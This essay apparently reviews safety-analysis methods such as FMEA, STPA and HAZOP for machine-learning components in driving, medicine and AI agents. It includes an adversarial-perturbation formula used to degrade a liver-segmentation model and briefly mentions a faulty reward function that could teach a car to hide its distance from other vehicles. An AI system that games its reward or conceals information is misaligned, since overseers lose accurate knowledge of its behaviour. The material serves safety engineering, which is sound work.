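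This objection was much stronger before 2026. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws in 18 small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the written clinical protocol and the raw weights, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three of the 433 parameters in each. Fourteen of the repairs left every correct decision intact across about 420,000 test requests.

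Some faults in much larger networks can also be located. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-6 Astra examined a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu then gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score to between 51.4% and 58.1% by changing only how the model turns its final calculations into words. Because two quite different edits relieved the same symptom, it is hard to say that the fault was in one particular place.

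In the radiotherapy study, Claude could not reliably tell when a network was healthy. It cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. Simply running every network against the protocol separated the flawed ones from the healthy ones in less than a second, but that check depended on having an exact protocol, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

Salay and colleagues were right that some "neural" faults are ordinary ones and that a learned component fails by giving wrong outputs. But they also concluded that nothing about the failure analysis needs to change, and the clustering of errors is the best reason to reject that conclusion. They did accept that parts of the standard do not carry over, since by their own count about 40% of the techniques it lists for individual software components do not apply to machine learning at all.

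### From a weakness to a crash

A cracked solder joint in a car's radar may do no harm until a pothole shakes it open. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, describe a similar chain for the deep neural networks (DNNs) that interpret sensor data in highly automated driving (HAD). A network has a latent weakness, which they call an **insufficiency**. A **triggering input** causes this weakness to produce an error, such as a missed pedestrian or a wrong estimate of position. Whether the error causes the car to fail depends on the situation and the rest of the system.

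An inspector with a microscope could find the crack before the pothole exposed it. Insufficiencies are harder to find in advance because they generally become apparent only when an input triggers them.

The radiotherapy networks are a good example because the researchers planted the weakness, so they knew exactly what it was. Under the protocol, a physicist must look at any request that breaks the rule on dose to the jawbone or the rule on maximum dose to the tumour. In the training data for some networks, every request that broke the jawbone rule also broke the maximum-dose rule. Those networks learned to ignore the jawbone dose. They would have passed any test drawn from similar data, because the maximum-dose rule alone always gave the right answer there. The triggering input was a request that broke only the jawbone rule. The four networks in the Nusrat and Nusrat pilot caught none of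 these requests and would have sent every one to automatic planning.

Sämann and colleagues sort insufficiencies into five groups and claim that these cover the subject comprehensively.

| Insufficiency | Example |
|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | A network trained on European-looking cities is less accurate in Asia |
| Lack of robustness | Dust or insects on the lens reduce accuracy |
| Lack of explainability | Nobody can establish which features decided the output |
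| Lack of plausibility | The network detects a pedestrian where the laws of physics rule one out |
| Lack of efficiency | The network needs more time or memory than the car can spare |

The first two fit the chain well, but the others fit less well. A lack of explainability makes wrong outputs harder to investigate, but it does not make any output wrong. An implausible pedestrian is already an error, so it cannot also be the hidden weakness that causes the error. The list is useful to a team looking for causes, but it mixes causes with effects and obstacles to analysis.

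This table lists dirt on the lens as an example of an insufficiency, although under the replacement test it counts as a domain-specific fault. Both classifications are reasonable, because dirt can cause the network to miss a pedestrian in two ways. If mud covers the part of the picture where the pedestrian is, no program can find the pedestrian, and someone has to clean the lens. If the network misses a pedestrian whom a person could still easily spot through a thin smear, the dirt has triggered a weakness in the network. An analyst who records only "dirty lens" will probably specify a washer and leave the network unchanged.

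Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, builds a similar chain on the fault, error and failure model of Avižienis and colleagues. He starts with causes such as limited training data and adds a stage between the model's error and the system's failure, in which other software checks the model's output. This software might compare the output with radar data, or reject the detection of a pedestrian who appears to move impossibly fast. A failure occurs when this stage does not compensate enough for an error and the system can then act unsafely.

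Burton also defines what it means for the system to be acceptably safe. The engineers write down assumptions A about the inputs and guarantees G about the outputs. For the braking car, A might be that the pedestrian is within 40 metres and at least half visible, and G might be that the detector finds the person in at least eight of any ten successive frames. The system is acceptable if

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

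where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. This partly answers the objection about specifications. The engineers still cannot define a pedestrian completely, but they can say how far away, how well hidden and how often missed a pedestrian may be before they count the result as a failure.

Burton's model leaves out faults in the hardware and software that run the network, because existing standards cover them. The car industry now divides the work similarly. ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI systems and models, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation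 to the data and tools. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that the document recommends deriving safety requirements partly from insufficiencies found in operation. This is sensible, but some of those requirements will come too late for the first cars on the road.

### Distribution shift

The probability in Burton's condition depends on which inputs the car meets, and that can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If a tenth of the test images show night scenes, the overall miss rate is

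0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

If the manufacturer then sells the car in northern Norway, where half of winter driving might be in the dark, the rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

This is a **distribution shift**, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Here only the mixture changed. The inputs can also be new, as when a network trained on European streets is used in Asia. The correct answer can change too. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three of the radiotherapy networks on labels based on an outdated dose threshold, so the networks applied the old rule correctly and gave answers that were now wrong.

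Neither test gives a clear result for distribution shift. One example, also from Sämann and colleagues, is a change in the camera's mounting position. Hand-written code that calculates distances from the camera's height would also go wrong, so the fault seems to persist under the replacement test. But a programmer could correct the height in one line, while the network has no setting for it and may need new training images. On the transfer test, distribution shift affects models in every field, but this particular shift will never affect a hospital's model.

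The tests fail because distribution shift is a relation between a model and its setting. A Norwegian winter is not a fault, and the model is no worse than it was in the factory. Avižienis and colleagues said that deciding what counts as the cause requires judgment, and here two people could reasonably disagree.

The practical approach is to record the domain-specific fault and the model failure as separate entries. The first might be "a garage refits the camera at a different angle after replacing the windscreen", and the second "accuracy falls when the viewing angle changes". The entries need different owners because the first leads to a calibration step in the repair manual and the second to more varied training data. With only one entry, the garage and the machine-learning team can each assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

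Burton uses his model to fill in an FMEA-style table for a pedestrian detector. For distribution shift, one of the causes in the table, he lists no measure at the design stage, only detection of unfamiliar inputs while the system is running. But design-stage measures are possible when people can foresee the change. A company that plans to sell cars in Japan, for example, can photograph Japanese streets first. Detection at runtime may also be less effective than the table implies. In the Norwegian example, every night-time image is of a familiar kind, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have nothing to flag.

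### What do fault records show?

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a count of how many problems in AI agents come from learned behaviour and how many from everything else. AI agents are systems that use a language model to plan steps and operate tools such as databases and web browsers. The researchers collected 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular GitHub projects, and classified a sample of 385 by hand.

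The published counts for the four main groups add up to 370. Applying the replacement test to them gives roughly the following result.

| Group | Faults | Would they remain if hand-written code replaced the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Yes. Examples are incompatible software packages, poor error handling and wrong documentation |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Mostly. Many are wrong settings, outdated calls to the model's provider, or faulty rules for when to stop |
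| Context and memory | 67 | Partly. Some arise because the model's output does not have a fixed format |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Nearly all. Examples are missing passwords and wrong file paths |

The infrastructure and tools groups together account for 217 of the 370 faults, or 59%. The largest category, with 72 faults, is problems with software packages and installation, which are familiar to any programmer.

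Forty-eight of the faults in the reasoning group occur where the agent's software communicates with the language model. In one, the provider changed its interface and the agent's old requests stopped working. This fault had nothing to do with learning, but it would disappear if hand-written code inside the agent replaced the model, because there would be no provider to call. The replacement test should therefore use hand-written code behind the same interface, in which case the fault remains.

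The faults closest to being intrinsic involve the format of the model's output. Shah and colleagues attribute 101 faults to mismatched data formats, the most common root cause. These faults often occur when a language model sends loosely structured text to a program that accepts only one structure. Hand-written code would produce the same structure every time. However, the category also includes mismatches between two ordinary programs, and the usual repair is a better check in the receiving program.

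Few of the records describe faults in the model's behaviour alone. In a separate classification by symptom, 24 of 352 faults involved odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role. Shah and colleagues traced half of those to software that did not properly track the agent's progress through its task.

Intrinsic failures may be more common than the sample suggests. The sample consists of problems that developers closed and code changes that they accepted, so it mostly covers what code can fix. If an agent misreads a contract and writes a confident, wrong summary, the program does not crash. The user may not notice the error, and one who does has little reason to report it to the agent's maintainers, who cannot retrain the model.

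One of the 145 developers surveyed for the study made a similar point, describing many failures as cases where the output "looks correct but is logically wrong". Overall, respondents rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, and 122 said the list broadly matched their experience. But they rated whether each fault type was relevant, not how often it occurred, so their answers can't be used to correct the proportions. A better count would start with a random sample of tasks that agents had completed. People would check the results and trace each wrong one to its cause, including errors that no code change could fix.

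## What do hazard analyses of whole AI applications find, and what do they miss?

An FMEA can list dirt on the lens and a weakness in the detector in separate rows, but whether the car hits someone depends on how the detector responds to images taken through the dirty lens. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) measured this kind of interaction for a car's front camera in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They carried out an FMEA of the camera, simulated the failures in tens of thousands of street photographs, and ran learned models on the altered images.

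### Camera failures

Ceccarelli and Secci divided the camera into five components: the lens, the body, the sensor that turns light into numbers, the filter that lets the sensor record colour, and the processor that cleans up the picture. They listed 26 failures. Gravel can crack the lens, water can condense on it, and a laser from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) can damage the image sensor. The processor can also fail to remove the coloured fringes that lenses produce around objects. For each failure, they recorded whether the camera delivers an altered picture or none at all.

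Ceccarelli and Secci had no data on which to base risk ratings, so they left them out of the analysis and ran experiments instead. Their software blurs a photograph, lays an image of scratches or raindrops over it, or blacks out some of its pixels. They varied the strength and pattern to produce 130 versions of the failures, applied each version to about 500 photographs taken around Karlsruhe, and tested six trained detectors on the altered images. Four detectors use a single camera. The other two use a pair of cameras, only one of which was faulty.

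They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of cars a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. A perfect detector scores 100%. These are the results for the four single-camera detectors.

| Condition of the picture | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 86–89% |
| Dirty lens, average of 36 patterns | 84–88% |
| Scratched lens, average of 16 patterns | 82–87% |
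| Rain on the lens, average of 5 patterns | 67–74% |
| Mild colour fringes | 23–56% |
| Stronger colour fringes with blur | 1–14% |
| Colour filter not working | Below 10% |

Losing the colour made these detectors almost useless, although a person can find the cars in a black-and-white photograph about as easily as in a colour one. Anyone who rated severity by looking at the pictures would therefore probably get this order of severity wrong. None of the detectors had been trained on pictures with altered colours. The fault is in the camera, but the size of its effect depends on how the detector was trained, so an engineer could either check the filter or retrain the model.

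The scores probably exaggerate the danger in some cases. A detection counted only if the detector's box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, and a car whose detector misplaced the box slightly might still brake in time. The scores also cover only car detection, so they don't show how a dirty lens affects pedestrian detection.

The second experiment came closer to measuring harm. Ceccarelli and Secci put 17 of the failures into a driving simulator, in which a learned agent drove through a town using one camera and the car's speed. They made 150 runs with each failure and 150 with clean pictures, about 80 hours of driving. The car collided four times with clean pictures and five times with a single dead pixel, which is no real difference. The worst failures were a black picture, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Even with a black picture, the car completed some of the straight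 runs because it kept driving forward and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened in turns.

Scratches had little effect on the detectors on average but were among the worst failures for the driving agent. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since the driving test used only one scratch pattern and much smaller pictures. Still, a camera manufacturer can't fill in the severity column alone, because the rating depends on the model that receives the picture. The carmaker may need to revise the rating whenever it retrains that model.

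This analysis starts from camera failures, so it leaves out the mistakes a detector makes on undamaged photographs. Those mistakes kept the score on undamaged photographs below 90%. The experiments also applied one failure at a time for the whole run, so they don't cover combined failures, such as rain on a scratched lens, or brief ones, such as a lens that mists over for a few seconds at a junction.

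### A medical model and the physician who checks it

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) analyses a whole clinical process instead of one device. It uses a method that American medical physicists developed for radiotherapy. The method starts with a map of the process, followed by an FMEA and a fault tree, and ends with a programme of quality checks. In the paper's example, a hospital scans a cancer patient, a model marks suspected tumours, and physicians use the scan and the marks to decide on treatment.

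Here are the worksheet rows for the model, with occurrence (O), severity (S) and detection (D) ratings.

| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data do not reach the model correctly | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Data do not reach the model correctly | Files in the wrong format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Model gives a wrong result | Computer breaks down | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
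| Model gives a wrong result | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model gives a wrong result | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Mercolli and colleagues warn that these numbers are only illustrative and that real ratings would also be subjective, so the reasoning behind them is more useful. Staff notice a network failure at once because the data does not arrive. They would probably also notice the output from an improper input, because it tends to look wrong. But if the model misses a tumour in an ordinary scan, the result looks like any other clean report, so the last row gets the worst possible detection rating.

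That row covers a great deal. Mercolli and colleagues demonstrate one of the things in it with a network that outlines the liver, trained on scans from 131 patients. On new scans, its outlines overlapped well with the correct ones, scoring 0.857 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They then altered a scan using the formula

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓC)

Here x is the original scan, C measures the model's error, and ∇ₓC is how that error changes with each pixel. The formula shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The altered scan looks almost identical to the original to a human viewer, but the network's outline was clearly worse on the altered scan.

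Deliberate alterations like this are unlikely in a hospital, and the occurrence rating of 3 is based on the assumption that nobody makes them. The same row would have to cover a new scanner with a different noise pattern, a type of tumour that was rare in the training data, and patients whose anatomy is unusual after surgery. These cases have different remedies, so the hospital can see from an RPN of 240 that it has a problem, but not what to do about it. An FMEA of the training steps could separate these cases.

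However, splitting the row could lower the failure's priority without any improvement in the model. If it became three rows with an occurrence of 1 each, each would have an RPN of 1 × 8 × 10 = 80 and rank below "human error" in the physicians' part of the worksheet, which has an RPN of 120.

The fault tree adds the physicians. This is the branch that involves the model:

```
Wrong prescription
└── AND
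    ├── The model's output is wrong
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Problem with the input
    │       └── Problem with the model
    └── The physicians do not notice
```

The fault tree has an AND gate because the model cannot treat patients itself, so its error reaches a patient only if the physicians also miss it. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that the hospital could in principle concentrate all its checks on the physicians' decision, and that repeating the FMEA could lower the model's detection rating. If that rating fell from 10 to 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 48.

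The lower rating is justified only if physicians catch enough of the model's errors, and Mercolli and colleagues don't report how many they catch. On their scale, a 10 means that more than 20% of failures go unnoticed, so physicians would have to catch at least 80% of the model's errors for the rating to drop below 10.

Physicians may well catch fewer tumours than if they had read the scans alone. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and a clean report gives a busy physician a reason to stop looking. Suppose the model misses a tumour in 100 of 10,000 scans. If physicians miss 10% of those tumours when they read the scans unaided, 10 patients could get the wrong treatment. If the clean report makes them less careful and they miss 40%, 40 patients could, and the detection rating goes back up to 10.

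Another problem, besides automation bias, is that a faint tumour is hard for both the model and the physician to see. The two inputs to the gate then have a common cause, like two sensors that share a power supply. The type of error also matters, because the physician has something specific to check when the model marks healthy tissue as a tumour, but has no mark to check when the model misses one.

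The hospital could make the review more independent by having physicians read each scan before they see the model's output, but they would then save little time, and Mercolli and colleagues expect faster work to be one of the benefits of such a model. It would take less time to plant known errors among the model's outputs and count how many the physicians correct. Mercolli and colleagues already recommend regularly testing the model with deliberately faulty inputs, and the planted errors would test its reviewers too. They also advise against relying on the review alone, since it would be the only barrier between a model error and the patient.

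### Accurate outputs that are dangerous

In the hospital example, the model contributes to harm only when its output is wrong. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) argue in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that an accurate output can also be dangerous. This challenges Salay and colleagues' view that a learned component fails by giving incorrect outputs.

A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component's output can put the whole system into a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues distinguish four, based on whether the output is accurate and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from testing.

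| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A car measures its distance from the lane markings correctly, but they are old markings that no longer apply | Small sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, and the car drifts out |
| **Unexpected performance** | A drone banks left to avoid an aircraft, which earned a high reward in training, but the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

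An output can also meet its specification and still cause a crash. Suppose the braking car's specification allows errors of up to 3 metres in the distance to an obstacle. The detector reports a lorry 32 metres away when it is really 30. The computer brakes just hard enough to stop after 31 metres, and the car hits the lorry. An analyst who asked only how the detector could violate its specification would not have a row for this failure.

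Smith and colleagues intend their modes to be used alongside FMEA. Distinguishing the modes is useful mainly because they need different remedies. If accurate outputs are dangerous, developers need to change what the model learns, for example by adding examples of roadworks to the training data. Unexpected behaviour is harder to prevent, so developers rely more on monitors that check outputs while the system runs, or on a second component that does the same job in a different way.

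However, the line between expected and unexpected depends on what the developers tested. One evening of trials with people in dark clothes would move the pedestrian example up a row, even though no one would be safer. Smith and colleagues support the scheme with examples but do not test whether it helps analysts find more hazards. The scheme also does not cover interactions between components, although they acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on these interactions.

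### Accidents in which no part breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses mainly on interactions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's work on accidents in the early 2000s. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts FMEA, which analyses failures to improve reliability, with STPA, which looks for unsafe states of the system. A system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its parts consistently do the wrong thing together.

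An STPA has four steps. The team first decides which losses to prevent, such as deaths or property damage, and identifies the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. In the braking car, the computer commands the brakes and the sensors provide its feedback. The driver also commands the brakes through the pedal.

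Next, the team takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list four possibilities, which look like this for the command to brake:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car does not brake for a stopped lorry |
| It is wrong for the situation | The car brakes hard for a shadow with another car close behind |
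| It comes too early or too late | The car brakes only after the driver has started to swerve |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped |

In the last step, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. Suppose the designers decided that a driver who presses the accelerator wants to take over, and programmed the computer to release the brakes when that happens. A warning sounds, the startled driver presses the wrong pedal, and the car speeds up towards the lorry. The pedal, the computer and the brakes have all worked as designed. An FMEA might list a pedal that sends a signal when nobody presses it, but in this scenario the pedal's signal was correct.

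Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. The first was a linear regression model that a Dutch project is developing to warn of sepsis in premature babies before clinicians suspect it. The second was a Canadian project that uses reinforcement learning to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. In the third, artists used text-to-image models to draw storyboards for videos. For each system they analysed three areas, including how developers build the model and how people use it, and this produced nine control diagrams. They drew on this work to write PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

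The steps of the analysis needed few changes, but the losses went well beyond injury and, for the storyboards, included loss of creativity and diversity. The most common of the three kinds of unsafe command was a malfunction, such as an insulin pump that cannot release the dose a patient needs, which an ordinary FMEA of the pump would also list.

The other two kinds, poor decisions and poor communication, better show what STPA adds. In the sepsis project, the people preparing the data could include a variable that already reflects a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. The model might then look accurate in testing because it was following the clinicians' judgment, yet give no early warning. In the storyboard case, a team building a model often uses data that another team collected earlier, and the two teams have no channel for reporting problems back.

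The control diagram also shows whether the physician or the system is in control, which the AND gate in the hospital's fault tree leaves out. A physician who may ignore the sepsis alarm controls the decision. If the hospital requires physicians to act on the alarm, the system partly controls them, and their review is a much weaker safeguard. Rismani and colleagues found that the order of control depended on how each organisation used the system, so the same software could need two different diagrams.

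PHASE describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits poorly when colleagues make a decision together. It is also hard to draw a useful boundary around the model, because developers choose its data and architecture but do not directly control what it learns. There is little evidence that beginners can use the guideline, since the lead author carried out the three analyses and four people tested an early draft.

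### HAZOP for learned components

In HAZOP, the method that Huck and colleagues found most familiar to robotics professionals, a team works through guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". In 2022, Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted it for systems with learned components as HILLS, described in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock.

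HILLS examines the robot at three levels, adding guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" for the two levels that concern the model.

| Level | Deviation | Possible result | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No data from the camera | The robot drifts off course | A second, acoustic guidance system |
| Development of the model | Wrong labels on the training images | Low accuracy | Check the labels |
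| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features | Wrong outputs | Use explanation methods to locate the cause |

The entries become less useful further down. An engineer could buy and install the first remedy, but the last is effectively advice to investigate, and it is hard to see how a team would know that a layer's features were "wrong" before the outputs went wrong.

The middle level is more promising, because it treats labelling and data collection as steps that can go wrong and includes attackers who contaminate the training data. But an FMEA with a row for each development step could contain the same entries, so HILLS mainly gives the team better prompts. It also doesn't address the objection about interactions very well, since it links problems at different levels partly by matching guide words. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this only works if the experts happen to choose the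 same words. They also sketch a way to make the links with a network of probabilities, using made-up numbers.

### Direct comparisons

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image product. They interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such models, held workshops with 15 artists, and analysed three stages with each method.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
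|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| **Total** | **47** | **47** |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally thorough, because the lists were not meant to be complete. The lists' contents are more informative. Both methods found filters that let through or removed too much. Both also found that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups might then find that the product doesn't recognise their words.

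Only STPA found problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethics and safety might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The product team might also adjust the image model without seeing what the output filter was blocking. Both are realistic ways for a company to release a harmful product even if no software malfunctions.

This difference may come more from the diagrams than from the methods. The FMEA of the training data listed six filtering steps, none of which was "the safety team sends its requirements". If that step had been listed, "sends them too late" would have been an obvious failure mode. STPA still has an advantage here, because its second step requires the analyst to draw the teams, whereas an analyst doing an FMEA can leave them out. The same lead author also conducted all six analyses using the same interviews, so ideas from one method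 could easily have carried over to the other.

Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a car system that warns of a collision and then brakes, and concluded that they gave similar results. Their FMEA covered software defects, timing and errors at the interfaces between components, so it already included some of the interactions that FMEA supposedly misses. The system had a camera and radar, but they chose a simple version of its object detection, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would perform on a learned detector.

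Two other studies compared methods on automatic emergency braking, but for different purposes. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2022), Sun, Li and Zio applied all four methods, including FRAM, which is used to study how normal variations in different functions can combine to cause problems. They judged the methods using a theory of why people accept new technology, which is better suited to showing which methods engineers would be willing to use than which hazards they would miss. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary STPA with their own extension, DeepSTPA, which also covers the model's development and the functions of its layers.

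There is some evidence that STPA can prevent incidents, but it comes from an online service, not an AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. If someone had done the analysis at the start, finding those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and an FMEA might have found some of the same defects.

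Rismani and colleagues could examine little of the text-to-image model's internals with either method, because they found its architecture difficult to break into components for an FMEA and equally difficult to draw as a control structure for STPA.

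## How is FMEA applied to a model and the pipeline that produces it?

Because an FMEA with a row for every weight of a neural network would be useless, teams may treat the whole model as one item and list the ways its outputs can fail. They may instead analyse the process of developing and monitoring the model, from deciding which data to collect to checking how the model performs in use.

Manufacturers have the same choice with physical products. A design FMEA of a brake actuator covers the ways the actuator can fail, while a process FMEA covers mistakes in the factory, such as fitting a bearing without grease. The effect of a factory mistake is a failure mode of the product. Similarly, if a data team forgets to ask for images of people in wheelchairs, the effect may be a detector that misses these people. A team may not learn which step to correct if it analyses only the detector's functions,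 and it cannot tell which of a long list of possible mistakes could kill someone if it analyses only the process.

### Analysing the development process

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process FMEA to machine learning. Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and the sixth, Seifert, works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They found that safety standards call for a systematic analysis of how a model is developed but don't explain how to do one. For example, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists an FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on it.

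The ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps. The team requests data, collects it, stores it in one place, validates it and preprocesses it. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it on its target hardware, validates it there, and analyses feedback from use. A free template lists failure modes and causes for every step, with at least one countermeasure for each cause. The team adds its own ratings for severity, occurrence and detection.

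Here are five of the steps, with examples adapted to the braking car.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request data | Training set is incomplete | The request does not mention wheelchairs | Detector misses people in wheelchairs | Have road safety experts review the request |
| 4. Validate data | Distorted images reach training | The lens was dirty on the day of recording | Detector becomes less accurate | Compare recordings with a clean baseline |
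| 6. Train model | Model fits its training images too closely | The images are too similar to one another | Detector does badly on unfamiliar streets | Cross-validation |
| 9. Deploy model | Model runs too slowly | The car's processor is weaker than the cloud servers | Car detects pedestrians too late | Check speed and memory automatically before release |
| 10. Validate model | Test gives false confidence | Test images come from the same drives as the training images | Nobody notices the detector's weaknesses | Collect an independent test set |

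In cross-validation, the team might split its data into five parts and train the model five times, each time testing it on the part left out. A model that has merely memorised its training images will do badly on these tests. But if none of the five parts contains a wheelchair, no test will reveal that the detector misses wheelchair users. A mitigation in one step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one, so the team needs to analyse every step.

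Some of the failures are easy to overlook because they happen between teams or machines. For example, the clocks of different sensors may be out of sync. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its camera and radar clocks are that far apart, their measurements of the distance to a parked lorry will differ by 2.8 metres. A model trained on the combined data would learn from contradictory examples. Schmitt and colleagues recommend synchronising the sensors in real time and checking them against each other. They also advise against letting a model keep learning after its release, because nobody will have validated what it learns.

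Several of the remedies don't fit the failures they are listed with. If the team has chosen the wrong learning algorithm, the paper suggests tuning the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose, but tuning doesn't replace the algorithm. For poorly designed input features, the paper suggests documenting all transformations of the data, which helps to find the mistake later but does not prevent it. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), a webinar held two months after the paper was presented, Schmitt gave better advice on algorithms, which was to train two or three candidate models in the same way and compare them.

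Schmitt also said the method rests on the idea that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". That is reasonable in a factory, where engineers know how the torque on a bolt affects its grip and can set a tolerance, but nobody has a similar formula for how many images of wheelchairs a detector needs or what else it will learn from them. A team could therefore follow all eleven steps carefully and still produce a model with a dangerous weakness. Schmitt and colleagues describe the method as one part of a larger safety case, and Seifert said at the webinar that it was no "silver bullet" for unknown hazards.

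The eleven steps did not include labelling the data. Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at Torc, explained at the webinar that a model may fail on certain inputs because the people labelling the images repeatedly made the same mistake, even though the images themselves are fine. Engineers often respond to such failures by deciding to improve the training data, but if they collect more images and label them the same way, they will reproduce the fault.

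### The 2026 follow-up

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by adding a step for constructing the "ground truth", the answers that a model learns to reproduce. The step also covers reward signals, which robots that learn by trial and error use instead of labelled answers. The worksheet can now include faulty reward functions, such as the one that could teach a car to hide its distance from other vehicles.

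The follow-up also added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The team needs this step to rate severity soundly, because a missed pedestrian is harmless if the detector only counts visitors to a park, but possibly fatal if it controls a car's brakes. For a car, the severity ratings have to come from the analysis of the whole vehicle, while estimates of how often things go wrong come from the individual parts and processes.

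The other changes were new criteria for rating severity, occurrence and detection, and a comparison of the worksheet's contents with the requirements of five standards and technical documents. The new criteria were needed because the usual ones had proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning.

The follow-up illustrates the new steps with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and adds perspectives from the car industry, aerospace, industrial robotics and defence. These applications exposed gaps in the original version and suggest that teams in different industries can use the method. They are weaker evidence that the method makes products safer. The abstract calls it "proven" but gives no figures for hazards found or failures prevented. Schmitt and Pennar helped create the method and co-wrote the follow-up, so its developers are among those judging its success.

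### Analysing the model's functions

The joint FMEA handbook from AIAG and VDA lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be missing, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. These categories suit a brake actuator, which can brake too weakly, too hard, too late or without a command. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, asked whether the categories also suit an AI component.

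They found that the answer depends on the kind of output. Their example is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. The AI module reports the limit, which is one of a fixed set of categories, and the distance to the sign, which is a continuous quantity. The distance can be excessive, for example if the module reports 80 metres when the sign is 60 metres away. But a category is simply right or wrong, so Campean and colleagues dropped "degraded" and "excessive" for categorical outputs. This is how they would classify failures in reporting the limit:

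| What the module reports | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No function |
| The wrong limit, at the right time | Partial function |
| The right limit, too early | Early function |
| The right limit, slightly late | Intermittent function |
| The right limit, much too late | No function |

"Early function" is a new category. Under the handbook's list, one team might classify an early signal as "unintended" and another as "intermittent". Campean and colleagues expect the new category to reduce such differences and to remind engineers that a correct output can come too soon. A car that slows for a speed limit beginning 300 metres further on may surprise the driver behind.

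The list also comes with a rule that if a function receives a wrong input, the failure belongs to the function before it. Under this rule, a picture blacked out by mud would count as a camera failure. The rule is harder to apply to a picture taken through a thin smear, which a person could still read. The analyst has to know how clear the camera's pictures are supposed to be, and few specifications define this in terms of what a neural network needs.

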